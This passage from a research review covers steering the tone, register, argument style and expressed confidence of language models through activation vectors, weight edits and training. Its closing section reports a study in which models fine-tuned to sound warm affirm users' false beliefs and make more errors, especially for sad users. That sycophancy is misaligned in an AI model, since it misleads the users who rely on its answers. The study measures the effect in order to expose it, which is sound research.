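Real models are more complicated, since the vector usually enters at a middle layer and later layers process the result, but Taimeskhanov and colleagues found the same rise and fall when they checked their predictions on eleven language models. A very strong push also outweighs the information from the prompt. In the two-number example, a strength of 10 changes (3, 6) to (43, −14), which comes almost entirely from the steering vector and resembles neither the casual texts nor the formal ones. Taimeskhanov and colleagues cite earlier work in which large strengths harmed a model's performance about as much as halving the computation used to train it.

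The location of the peak depends on the prompt, so no single strength is best for every request. Strengths also aren't comparable across studies. Fan and colleagues made vectors by subtracting averages and by training a simple classifier, and on two of their three models, the classifier's vectors needed strengths about 20 times larger for a similar effect. The 0.15 strength from the human evaluation applies only to the vectors and model used there, with the vectors added at every layer.

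### Directions for tone, audience and register

The emotion vectors came from Reddit comments on many subjects. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) controlled the content more tightly. They had GPT-4o invent 221 events, such as a restaurant changing the time of a reservation, and describe each with a good and a bad outcome. GPT-4o wrote each description once in each of four tones (formal, casual, enthusiastic and restrained) and once for each of four audiences (specialists, the general public, children and peers), which made 3,536 texts.

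Du and colleagues first looked for a direction that separated good outcomes from bad ones. The direction they found was, on average, almost the same in every tone and for every audience. But it typically accounted for only 17 to 30% of the difference between the two texts in a pair, measured by squared length, and much of the rest varied systematically with tone and audience. So the models don't represent whether news is good fully separately from how it is told, and steering tone carelessly might also change the sentiment. To prevent this, the researchers removed the part of each tone vector that lay along the sentiment direction.

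In the next test, a prompt asked Llama for one sentence in a particular tone while the vector pushed towards the opposite tone, for example casual when the prompt asked for formal. GPT-4o compared each steered sentence with four others: one unsteered, one steered in a random direction, one steered towards a wrong tone and one steered away from the vector's target tone, towards its opposite. It judged the steered sentence closer to the target in 92.8% of 608 comparisons, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 93.6% of the same comparisons. The steered sentence won 318 of 320 comparisons for switches between formal and casual, but 128 of 160 for enthusiasm, where most of the rest were ties. Steering preserved the good or bad outcome in 150 of 152 sentences.

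The judges decided only which of two sentences was closer to the target tone, so a sentence could win all of these comparisons and still be only mildly casual. The check on outcomes was also too coarse to catch a furious complaint becoming a polite one, the kind of softening that *Casual as an Anchor* found in formal rewrites. The experiment shows that a vector can override an ordinary request, but it doesn't compare the two as ways of getting the target tone, because the prompts never simply asked for that tone.

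Two smaller tests suggest that the directions capture more than GPT-4o's habits. The formal–casual direction correctly ordered 18 of 20 sentence pairs written by a human. Another vector pushed text for specialists towards a child-friendly style. Claude Sonnet 5 chose the steered text over the unsteered text in 18 of 20 cases, but five of the 20 steered texts had visible flaws in their form.

Casual language differs so much between cultures that a model might need a separate direction for each language. Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026) tested this in *A Universal Vibe?* with English, Hebrew and Russian words that have both a literal and a slang meaning. For example, "fire" is literal in a sentence about a fire in London, but slang in "That movie was straight fire." Because the word is the same, a model can only tell the two meanings apart from the context.

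The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes each activation as a combination of a few features from a set of 131,072. For each language, they ranked the features by how much more often they were active for slang than for literal uses, and kept the top 100. Ten features at one layer of Gemma-2-9B were on all three lists. When the researchers shuffled the labels 10,000 times, the average overlap was 0.74 features and the highest was 7, so the overlap of ten is unlikely to be due to chance.

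They averaged the ten features' directions into one steering vector and had the model complete 20 sentence openings in nine languages, including six they had not used to find the features: German, Japanese, Hindi, Thai, Georgian and Amharic. GPT-4o mini scored formality from 0 to 1. Across those six languages, the average score fell from 0.548 at a strength of −150, the most formal setting, to 0.245 at a strength of 100. The model continued "Yo, that party was..." with "a lot of fun. I met some interesting people" at the formal end and "LIT last night!" at the informal end.

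Most of the change was on the informal side, so the vector was less useful for making text more formal. Adjusting its strength also gave only imprecise control. Correlations between strength and formality ranged from −0.33 in Georgian to −0.51 in Japanese, so strength explained roughly a tenth to a quarter of the variation between individual completions. Beyond a strength of 100, the text broke down. About 10% of the completions switched language, usually to English, so the shared features may lean towards English. GPT-4o mini's scores agreed only moderately with human ratings (a correlation of 0.62), and people rated only one of the six new languages, German.

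### Writing a style into the weights

A steering vector has to act on the model every time it writes. Xu and Sheng (2026), in *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing*, change the model's weights instead, the stored numbers that determine how it computes. They run 10,000 instructions through the model twice, once normally and once with a system prompt that describes a style, and average the difference in activations. After scaling this difference to length 1, they have a style direction r. They then edit each matrix W that writes into the model's running list of activations:

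W′ = W + α r rᵀ W

The term r rᵀ W picks out the part of the matrix's output that lies along r. Adding α times that part makes it 1 + α times as large and leaves the part perpendicular to r unchanged. For example, if r is (1, 0) and a layer would have added (0.2, 0.5) to the activations, an edit with α = 1.2 changes this to (0.44, 0.5). Subtracting the term instead weakens the style. After the edit, the model runs at its normal speed with no style instruction in the prompt.

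Xu and Sheng tested eight styles, including happy, sad, concise and poetic, on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. GPT-4 judged that 95% of the edited model's answers had the right style and rated their quality 7.13 out of 10, compared with 99% and 7.62 for a system prompt. Xu and Sheng write that the edit produces much higher adherence than system prompts, but their results show the reverse for single styles. The edit did better on mixtures of styles. When they added a pessimistic direction to a poetic one, 95% of the answers had the mixed style, compared with 75% for the system prompt.

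The best strengths again fell in a narrow range, from 1.1 to 1.4, and at 1.0 only 45% of the answers had the right style. The edited models lost about one point or less on most tests of knowledge and reasoning, but three to four points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Xu and Sheng suspect that the edit makes a model slightly more willing to state unverified things with confidence. Confidence wasn't one of the styles they tested, so this would be a side effect on content that a check on style can't detect.

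The method failed for very specific personas. For example, a botanist persona specialising in subtropical orchids gave inconsistent answers that lacked the expertise a prompt could draw out. The model also lost the style when it refused a harmful request, giving a standard short refusal instead.

### Prompts and vectors on the same test

Xu and colleagues compared the two approaches directly using SteerEval, their benchmark with three levels of targets. The first level is a broad intention, such as enthusiasm, the second is a manner of expressing it, and the third is a required word, such as "hooray". The benchmark covers three domains, each with eight targets per level.

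An answer's overall score, from 0 to 4, is the harmonic mean of its scores for expressing the target, following the user's instruction and writing fluently. A low score on any of the three lowers the overall score more than it would in an ordinary average. For example, scores of 1, 4 and 4 give 2 instead of 3.

The table shows the overall scores for Gemma-2-9B, averaged across the three domains. The trained vector comes from RePS, a method that learns it from pairs of good and bad answers.

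| Method | Broad intention | Manner | Required wording | All levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 | 0.81 |
| Prompt | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 | 3.10 |
| Prompt with three examples | 3.02 | 3.22 | 3.12 | 3.12 |
| Difference of averages | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 | 1.98 |
| Trained vector | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 | 2.56 |

The paper's text reports 2.76 for the difference of averages at the broadest level and 0.07 at the narrowest, but its detailed results imply 3.00 and 0.09. By either set of figures, the method works nearly as well as a prompt when the user has a broad intention and fails almost completely when the user wants a particular word. Prompts work about equally well at all three levels.

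At the broadest level, the difference vectors on Gemma expressed the target more strongly than a plain prompt (3.02 against 2.66), but lost that advantage by scoring worse on the other two measures. On Qwen and Llama, prompts with three examples beat both kinds of vector even at the broadest level. The vectors also benefited from more preparation, since each came from up to 70 pairs of example answers and the researchers tuned its strength beforehand.

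The failure on required words probably has to do with timing. A steering vector pushes every token in the same direction with the same force, but "hooray" needs to appear only once, where it makes sense. A push weak enough to keep the text fluent may never produce the word, and a stronger one may spoil the surrounding text. Vectors can produce a specific word when it is due next, as when Billa used one to make models answer "Paris" instead of "London".

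*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) supports this explanation. A prompt also works by changing activations, because each new token draws on the activations of the tokens before it. The researchers measured these changes, found that common steering methods reproduce them poorly, and built vectors whose strength varies from token to token. These did better than ordinary vectors and compared well with prompts at steering personas, but prompts were still better for complex instructions.

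SteerEval used GPT-4.1 mini for all scoring and tested models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on single questions with one target each, so it provides little evidence about long conversations or the largest models. But its main result agrees with other comparisons. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) cites several in which prompting remained a strong baseline and could give a better balance between control and text quality.

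### What each is good for, and who can use it

For most requests about tone, prompting works better than changing the model's activations. In a prompt, the user can set several conditions at once, specify a word or an audience, and make exceptions, such as a warm tone everywhere except in the paragraph about fees. Prompting needs no example texts, and the user can correct the request in the next message.

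Vectors are more useful than prompts for adjusting intensity gradually. Wang and colleagues argue that prompts offer only coarse categories, such as "beginner" and "expert", and can cause unpredictable jumps when a user tries to move between them. The results from Gemma suggest that vectors aren't very precise either, but they do provide a scale. Given enough examples, vectors can also capture a style that people recognise but can't describe. For instance, a publisher could make a vector from its back catalogue if it had comparable texts in other styles to subtract.

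The sliders in DimSteer also work through activations, and nobody has to name a style or collect examples of it first. Mallavarapu and Gu warn that the directions behind the sliders don't necessarily match real stylistic concepts, regardless of how the sliders are labeled.

A vector or a weight edit also takes up no space in the prompt. Xu and Sheng say that system prompts use up part of the text a model can consider at once and tend to have less effect as a conversation gets longer. That could matter to a company that wants the same voice in every reply.

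The main obstacle is access to the model. To add a vector, someone must be able to read and change the model's activations, and to edit the weights, they need a copy of them. Researchers can do this with models whose weights are public, such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen, and all the experiments in this section used such models. A company can also do it with its own models. Taimeskhanov and colleagues mention that Anthropic steered Claude 3 Sonnet by fixing the strength of individual features. Someone who uses a commercial model through a chat window normally has only the prompt and whatever settings the company provides. The company could add a slider that controls the strength of a vector, but it would decide which directions to offer and how far each could go.

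### Predicting whether a vector will work

Vectors are also unreliable from one request to the next. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues made vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven moved behaviour in the intended direction on average, but the effect varied widely and was often the opposite of what they intended. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that a vector may also stop working well after a small change in a prompt's wording. Trying many strengths and reading the results is slow, so several researchers have looked for earlier signs of success.

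Activations from the example texts can indicate how well steering will work before anyone tries it. Each pair of texts gives a difference in activations, and Braun and colleagues found that steering worked better when these differences pointed in similar directions and when the two sets of activations were well separated. The first result makes sense because an average of differences that point in many directions doesn't represent any of them well. Someone who wants a "witty" vector could first check whether the model represents their examples of wit consistently.

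Billa applies the model's final step, which turns activations into words, to the activations at earlier layers and records how often each layer already gives the right next word. The highest share at any layer was a good predictor of how well steering would work, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across 24 groups of concepts and five models. Steering worked well for continents, where the share was about 0.7, and hardly at all for whether a number is odd or even, where it was below 0.05. Measurements on a small model also predicted results on larger ones, so the check takes little compute. But Billa tested only single-token answers. A casual tone has no single right next word, so the method would need changes before it could predict anything about style.

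Fan and colleagues' predictor does cover style, but it works only after the model has started writing. It compares the activations with and without steering over the first few tokens, then predicts whether the full answer will show too little of the target, succeed or become incoherent. With steering vectors made by subtracting averages, its F1 score (where 1 is perfect) was about 0.8 for targets seen in training and 0.72 for new ones. It was best at spotting answers that would become incoherent, but it often mistook successes for cases of too little steering.

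The predictor is most useful for choosing a strength. Fan and colleagues ranked the possible strengths by predicted success and tried up to 20 of the most promising. This method found a working strength in about 98% of the cases where an exhaustive search could, while generating about 11% as much text. But many combinations of prompt and target have no strength that works, so a better search wouldn't help with those.

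## Controlling intellectual style: argument, reasoning and expressed certainty

A student who wants criticism of an essay might ask for a reader who is expert but brief, argues from evidence and doesn't caricature the other side. Two of these four settings concern how the text argues. Averaging the settings' steering vectors, the obvious way to combine them through a model's activations, tends to weaken each one. *Beyond Linear Steering* (Oozeer, Marks and colleagues, 2025) introduces K-Steering to address this problem and tests it on forms of argument as well as tones.

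### Six tones and ten ways of arguing

The researchers needed questions that a model could sensibly answer in many styles, so they had an OpenAI model write two sets. ToneBank contains 1,184 questions on subjects such as parenting, careers and nutrition, to be answered in six tones: expert, empathetic, cautious, casual, concise and helpful. DebateMix contains 978 debating questions, such as whether to abolish standardised tests, to be answered with ten ways of arguing.

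Some of the ten techniques in DebateMix are respectable. "Empirical grounding" relies on data and studies, "reductio ad absurdum" extends an opponent's logic until it becomes absurd, and "concession and pivot" grants a minor point before moving to stronger ones. But the list also includes straw man reframing, which oversimplifies an opponent's view to make it easier to refute, and shifting the burden of proof, which demands that the opponent disprove a claim. Logic textbooks usually class both as fallacies, so a model that is fully steerable on DebateMix can produce fallacious arguments on request.

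### Steering with a classifier's gradient

K-Steering begins with a classifier, a small neural network that reads a model's activations and gives each style a score. While the model writes, the method combines these scores into a single number, the loss:

L = average score of the styles to avoid − average score of the styles requested

A low loss means that the activations resemble the requested styles. The gradient of L, written ∇L, is the direction in which a small change to the activation a would raise the loss fastest, so the method takes a step of size α the opposite way:

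a′ = a − α∇L(a)

It can then recalculate the gradient at the new position and take another, smaller step. PPLM used the same idea in 2019 to strengthen one attribute at a time.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, x and y, and a user requests both "expert" and "concise", which a made-up classifier scores as x × y and 2x. For an activation of (1, 2), both scores are 2. The gradient of the loss is (−2, −0.5), so a step of size 0.5 adds (1, 0.25), which raises "expert" to 4.5 and "concise" to 4. An activation of (4, 0) already scores 8 for "concise" but 0 for "expert". The same calculation now adds (0.5, 1), which raises "expert" to 4.5 and "concise" only from 8 to 9.

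The push therefore depends on what the model is already writing, while a steering vector is the same every time. If both scores in the example were weighted sums of x and y, the gradient would be the same everywhere and K-Steering would just add a fixed vector.

### Results against simple vectors

Oozeer and colleagues compared K-Steering with difference-of-averages vectors. To steer toward several styles at once, they averaged the vectors. For each method and combination of styles, they searched for the highest steering strength at which GPT-4o mini still rated the text coherent. They then used a separate classifier on the model's last layer to estimate the probability that each requested style was present. The table shows the average rise in that probability compared with no steering.

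| Styles requested | Method | ToneBank, OLMo 7B | ToneBank, Llama 3B | ToneBank, Mistral 7B | DebateMix, OLMo 7B | DebateMix, Llama 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Vectors | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| One | K-Steering | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Two | Vectors | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| Two | K-Steering | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Three | Vectors | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
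| Three | K-Steering | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

K-Steering did better than the vectors in 14 of the 15 comparisons. According to the paper's text, it did better in all 15, but the vectors were ahead for pairs of tones on Mistral. The largest gains came with a single style, although K-Steering was designed to combine several. With three styles, neither method raised the probability by more than 0.09.

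The scoring may also have favoured K-Steering, because the classifier that measured success had the same design as the one that did the steering. Gradient-based steering might raise such a classifier's score without changing the text much. The researchers therefore took the combinations on which the two methods differed most and had GPT-4o mini judge the text itself. It chose K-Steering in four of five comparisons with either one or two styles, but in only two of five with three.

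When the researchers steered every layer of the Llama model at once, the classifier's gradient lost its advantage over averaged vectors. They tested six random pairs from DebateMix, steering towards one form of argument and away from another. Both methods usually scored around 0.8 out of 1, but the averaged vectors had a slightly higher mean score (0.78 against 0.75) and need far less computation. So the evidence that the gradient combines styles better is fairly weak.

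The study doesn't compare steering with prompting. This is a pity, because the researchers made the vectors from answers the models wrote when told to use a particular style. Prompts could evidently produce the styles already, and the experiment doesn't show whether steering produces them as well as prompting does.

### Whether the arguments were any good

Oozeer and colleagues used 171 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, to check whether steering damaged the models' knowledge. K-Steering left the average scores of the two models unchanged, while the simple vectors lowered Llama's score by up to 4.5 percentage points. However, the researchers ran this test only with the tones from ToneBank, and answering multiple-choice questions is very different from constructing an argument.

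The study's judges were told to ignore factual correctness when scoring the written answers. This makes sense for measuring style alone, but an answer full of invented statistics could get top marks for empirical grounding. Unlike a casual tone, an empirical argument needs particular facts, and a small model under pressure to cite data may well invent some, which the study can't detect.

### Stepwise, causal and analogical explanation

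A model can also set out its reasoning in different forms. For every token it has processed, it stores numbers called keys and values, which it uses to choose the next token. In *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) changed these numbers once, at the end of the prompt, and then let the model write normally. This took about 10 milliseconds per token, the same as without steering, while a vector applied at every new token took about 15.

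The researchers prepared five explanations for each of 20 school science questions, all reaching the same answer in different forms. They made a vector for each form and applied each vector to 20 new questions.

| Form | Pattern in the examples | New answers in that form |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise | "Step 1: … Step 2: …" | 95% |
| Causal chain | "If …, then … Therefore …" | 95% |
| Analogy | "This is similar to …" | 90% |
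| Strategy, then execution | "Strategy: … Solution: …" | 35% |
| Annotated deduction | "[Premise] → [Inference]" | 15% |

Belitsky and colleagues suspect that annotated deduction failed because the model's training data contained little of it. Many answers opened with a word in square brackets and then continued as ordinary prose.

They didn't report accuracy for this test, but it was probably poor. The model had only 360 million parameters and, without steering, got 24% of such questions right, about the same as guessing. One question asked what would happen to a planet that spun faster after a meteorite struck it. The obvious answer is that its days would get shorter. When steered towards analogy, the model compared the planet with Earth, but the comparison didn't explain anything. It wrote that fast-spinning planets "tend to have more massive cores".

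The same technique sometimes improved larger models' accuracy when the researchers used it to encourage step-by-step reasoning in general. The accuracy of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters rose from 74% to 79% on the science questions but fell from 69% to 67% on school mathematics. The model's answers also became much longer, so the gains may come from working through more steps, whatever form the steps take.

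### Backtracking and doubt in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out their working at length before they answer. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) studied smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1. They collected the models' working on 500 tasks, from logic puzzles to scientific reasoning, and had GPT-4o label the passages where a model abandoned one approach for another (backtracking), tested an idea on an example or expressed uncertainty. They then made a steering vector for each of these behaviors.

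In all three models tested, adding the vector for a habit made that habit more frequent on 50 new tasks, and subtracting it made the habit rarer. The vectors for backtracking and uncertainty pointed in somewhat similar directions, which makes sense because doubt often comes just before a change of approach. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) describes backtracking vectors made from the base model's activations, before any training in reasoning, so the direction seems to exist before the model develops the habit.

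Venhoff and colleagues measured how often reasoning habits such as backtracking appeared, but did not check whether the answers were right. They also cut off each response at 1,000 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model. Their results therefore can't show whether more backtracking means better reasoning or only more hesitation.

*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026), a later study of three models with 32 billion parameters, did measure accuracy. In about 87% of attempts, the model proposed only one distinct answer, but on average it proposed an answer about eight times before it finished, so much of the apparent doubt did not change the answer.

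The researchers had each model rate its confidence from 0 to 9 after each proposed answer, and made a vector from the difference between high and low ratings. When they added the vector partway through the reasoning, the models wrote about 1,300 fewer tokens on average, and when they subtracted it, about 2,500 more. Accuracy hardly changed, but the researchers had chosen steering strengths that kept it stable. Steering also changed the wording. In one example, the unsteered model proposed 107 and then immediately wrote that the answer might be smaller, while the steered model wrote that it had consistently arrived at 107 and would go with it.

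Adding confidence from the start made the working 8 to 20% shorter, but average accuracy fell by 0.4 to 2.3 percentage points, depending on the model. On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, one model's accuracy fell from 80.8% to 75.8%. When steering began only after the first 5,000 tokens, its accuracy was 79.2%. Chance may explain part of the drop because the competition has few problems, but it is plausible that doubt is useful early in the working but often not later.

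Cheng and colleagues also tried inserting a confident sentence after a proposed answer, without changing the activations. The models then tended to finish sooner than they did with a neutral sentence. A reasoning model generates each step from the text before it, so a confident phrase can change how the model proceeds as well as how it sounds.

### "Sound confident"

Telling a model to sound confident can hide its uncertainty from the reader. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time about the dates of minor treaties, and it writes, "The treaty was probably signed in 1848." A user who finds this timid tells it to sound confident, and it writes, "The treaty was signed in 1848."

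Over 100 such questions, both styles give the same 60 right dates and 40 wrong ones, so they score the same on accuracy. But removing "probably" changes the claim as well as its tone, because the 40 wrong dates are then stated as facts, with no warning that they might be wrong.

A measure called the Brier score does detect this. It is the average squared difference between the probability a text expresses and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. If "probably" conveys 60%, the two versions score:

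hedged: 0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.24

unhedged: 0.6 × (1 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0 − 1)² = 0.40

A user who asks a model to sound confident may still want to know when it is unsure. A model can sound timid because it uses too many words to express doubt, as in "I could be mistaken, but I believe it may possibly have been 1848." The reply "Probably 1848" is brisk and keeps the doubt. An instruction to sound confident can therefore mean either to express doubt more briefly or to express less of it, and a model can do the first without claiming to know more than it does.

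### Matching hedges to confidence

Even without steering, language models don't express uncertainty very well. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites evidence that they tend to favour decisiveness over expressing uncertainty. It also cites a finding that they are less likely to explain probabilities when a user's wording is anxious, so a user's tone can affect how much information about risk a model gives.

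Researchers who try to fix this have to decide what a hedge should match. One option is how often the model is right, known as factual calibration. The other is how consistently the model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly, known as faithful calibration. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, aimed for the second. For an answer with one claim, the faithfulness score is

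F = 1 − |D − C|

where D is how certain the wording sounds and C is the share of repeated answers that don't contradict the claim. If 60% of the repeated answers are compatible with 1848, then C is 0.6. A flat statement has a D of 1, so F is 0.6. The researchers use "likely" for confidence between 0.55 and 0.70. Taking the middle of that range as D gives an F of about 0.98.

The researchers asked each model thousands of factual questions, ten times each, added the appropriate hedge to every answer and trained the model on the results. They then averaged faithfulness over different levels of confidence, so a score of 0.5 means the hedges are unrelated to the model's consistency and 1 means they match it perfectly. A 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.52 at first, 0.58 when the prompt asked it to express uncertainty and 0.78 after training. Accuracy fell by up to 3.6 percentage points, depending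 on the test and how they added the hedges. The model's mix of answers to each question hardly changed, so the training mostly altered how the model presented its answers.

Some of the new hedges were strange. Asked who directed *Two of Us*, the trained model replied that it was "unlikely" that Bryan Elsley did. More than half of its answers on the main test used "impossible" or "almost impossible", because the researchers had assigned these words to answers with a consistency below 20%. Inconsistent answers show that a model doesn't know, not that any one answer is impossible, so "I don't know, but perhaps Bryan Elsley" would be a better hedge. Turning ignorance into a denial is another way the method can change an answer's content.

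*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) separates the level of confidence from its wording. The researchers first trained a model to give each sentence a numerical confidence score, rewarding scores that matched the model's consistency. The reward was larger if the model could also predict how close the match would be. A second model then replaced the scores with hedges that suited the user's preferred style and audience.

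On a refined version of the same score, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters rose from 0.60 to 0.82, and Qwen3 of the same size rose from 0.54 to 0.83. Neither model became less accurate. GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, even with prompts designed to help, though OpenAI and Google have since released newer models. Because the confidence number comes before the wording, a user could switch from "the evidence suggests" to "I'd bet on it" without changing how much confidence the text expresses, provided readers take the two phrases to mean the same.

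A model can be consistent and still be wrong. If it gives the same wrong date every time, its C is 1, so the most faithful wording states the error with certainty. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) matched wording to the likelihood of being correct instead. They estimated a model's confidence, corrected it with a formula fitted to questions with known answers, and looked up phrases that conveyed the corrected level. A language model then rewrote the answer with those phrases. This reduced two measures of error by up to 66% and 58%, and worked better than asking the model to hedge. But the method requires a set of known answers, and a correction fitted to one subject may be less reliable on another.

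Readers disagree about how much confidence a hedge expresses. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026), native speakers of seven languages read hedged answers and gave the lowest and highest confidence each might express. The ranges were typically 22 to 29 percentage points wide. Italian and Hindi speakers read more confidence into the most doubtful phrases than most of the others did, and Japanese speakers read less into the most certain ones. Readers can therefore interpret an answer as expressing a fairly wide range of confidence even when the level is set exactly inside the model.

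### Changes that leave the claims alone

Under the earlier test, an edit changes only style if both texts give the reader the same information. The test works better if that information includes how strongly a text makes each claim. Replacing "probably" with "most likely" then passes, at least roughly, but deleting "probably" fails. The result depends on the particular edit, so the same request can pass in one answer and fail in another.

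A model can safely shorten an answer by cutting greetings, repetition and padding, but cutting a condition can mislead the reader. Shortening "You can take this with alcohol unless you have liver disease" to "You can take this with alcohol" is dangerous for readers with liver disease. ToneBank includes a concise tone, but Oozeer and colleagues didn't check whether it preserved such qualifications. The shorter working in the study by Cheng and colleagues is a different kind of brevity, because it affects how a model reaches an answer, not how much of the answer the reader sees.

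Scepticism is harder to classify because it can mean either testing a claim or doubting it. A model giving a sceptical explanation of autumn leaves can check whether the usual account explains red leaves, then accept the parts that hold up. That adds reasoning, but needn't weaken any claim that deserves confidence. If the model instead adds "supposedly" and "some say" to well-established facts, it expresses less certainty than the evidence supports. ToneBank's definition of a cautious tone mixes reasoning with expressed certainty, since it includes both presenting several perspectives and hedging. The judges scored whether the tone was present, so an unwarranted hedge about the boiling point of water could count as much as a justified one about next year's house prices.

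The reasoning experiments offer some hope that the two are separable. Cheng and colleagues made a model check its work more often without much effect on its accuracy. But they used problems with definite answers. On questions about historical causes or morality, more checking may only make the model's answers less informative.

Controlling a model's willingness to disagree can change the content of its answers as well as their style. A model can disagree bluntly ("No, that's wrong") or gently ("I see why you'd think so, but the figures point the other way"), but whether it disagrees should depend on whether the user is right. A model told to disagree more often will dispute some true statements, and one told to disagree less often will drift towards sycophancy. It therefore makes sense to control how directly a model disagrees once it has a reason to.

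None of these studies measured whether steering a model's style also changes the position it takes. DebateMix comes closest, since several of its styles are ways of answering an opponent, but it doesn't report which side the steered answers took. A model steered towards moral framing might support abolishing standardised tests when it would otherwise have opposed it, and still get a perfect score for style. This would be easy enough to check by asking for a one-word verdict on each question, with and without steering, and counting how many change.

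## Training a model to be warmer, and what else changes

The most direct tests of whether changing a model's tone also changes its answers have looked at warmth. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to sound warmer. The warmer models gave more wrong answers, especially to users who said they were sad.

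Sycophancy means sacrificing accuracy or candour to please users. Ibrahim and colleagues use a narrower, measurable definition, under which an answer is sycophantic if it affirms a belief the user has stated, whether or not the belief is correct. A model can be warm without being sycophantic, just as a doctor can kindly tell a frightened patient that a home remedy won't work.

### Training on friendlier replies

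The five models were GPT-4o, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 (32 billion parameters) and two sizes of Llama 3.1 (8 billion and 70 billion). For training data, the researchers took 1,617 conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share. The sample covered factual, creative and technical requests. It also included refusals, so that the models wouldn't learn to stop refusing.

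GPT-4o then rewrote the 3,667 replies in these conversations to make them warmer. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), the study's preprint, includes the instructions. GPT-4o had to keep every fact, avoid emojis and add little length, while offering reassurance, validating the user's feelings and writing as if to a trusted friend. The researchers compared 50 rewrites with the originals, then fine-tuned each model on the full set.

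To check that the models had become warmer, they used a score based on how likely a small language model finds a text after different openings:

warmth = log P(text after "My friend said") − log P(text after "The stranger said")

The real score averages over several relationships, such as mentor and idol on one side and examiner and dictator on the other. People who rated a sample of the outputs also found the trained models warmer. Most of the increase in warmth came in the first two passes through the data, so the researchers tested the models after the second pass.

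### More mistakes, especially for sad users

The tests covered general knowledge (TriviaQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), conspiracy theories and medicine (MedQA). The models answered in their own words, and GPT-4o marked the answers. Before warmth training, error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. The training raised them by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, higher than these averages.

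*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study, gives the example of the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models call it a hoax, but a warm model's answer began, "Coughing is an interesting response when someone is experiencing a heart attack".

The researchers then added a sentence about the user's mood, the user's relationship with the model or how much was at stake. In another version they added a wrong belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals on the same questions.

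| Added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| High or low stakes | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Any emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The gap in error rates between the warm and original models widened by 60% when users expressed sadness, but anger and happiness made no significant difference. The gap also widened, to 11 percentage points, when users stated a wrong belief. It was already about 7 points when they stated no belief, so only about 4 points come from greater sycophancy.

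### Three explanations for the errors

One possible explanation is that models learn from human text to associate warm language with agreement, because people often soften hard truths to protect a relationship. Training a model to use warmer language could then also make it agree more. Ibrahim and colleagues expected this result before they ran the experiment. They suggest that human raters may strengthen the association by rewarding warm answers over correct ones earlier in a model's training.

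Alternatively, the fine-tuning data may have taught the models to agree. GPT-4o was instructed to keep the facts but also to reassure people and validate their feelings, and it may have softened some corrections. A check of 50 replies out of 3,667 could easily miss this. *Same Change, Different Meaning* found that even a judge looking for altered claims tends to overlook them when they are part of a broader rewrite.

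The researchers also tested whether fine-tuning had damaged the models, regardless of the tone it taught. The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU and school mathematics, except that the smallest Llama lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They refused harmful requests about as often as before. Their answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters instead of 877, but controlling for length reduced the estimated effect only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

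In the most informative control, the researchers rewrote the same conversations in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral) and trained Qwen, the larger Llama and GPT-4o on them. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, and they made fewer errors than the warm models throughout. This suggests that the warm models' extra errors came from the warmth rather than from fine-tuning on these conversations in itself.

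Training a model to be colder also changes its style, however. A direct, concise style suits factual questions, so it might have offset some general damage. The GPT-4o comparison is also less exact than the others because the researchers had to use a lower learning rate for the cold version. Training the models on the original replies would be a cleaner control.

### A control with no change of tone

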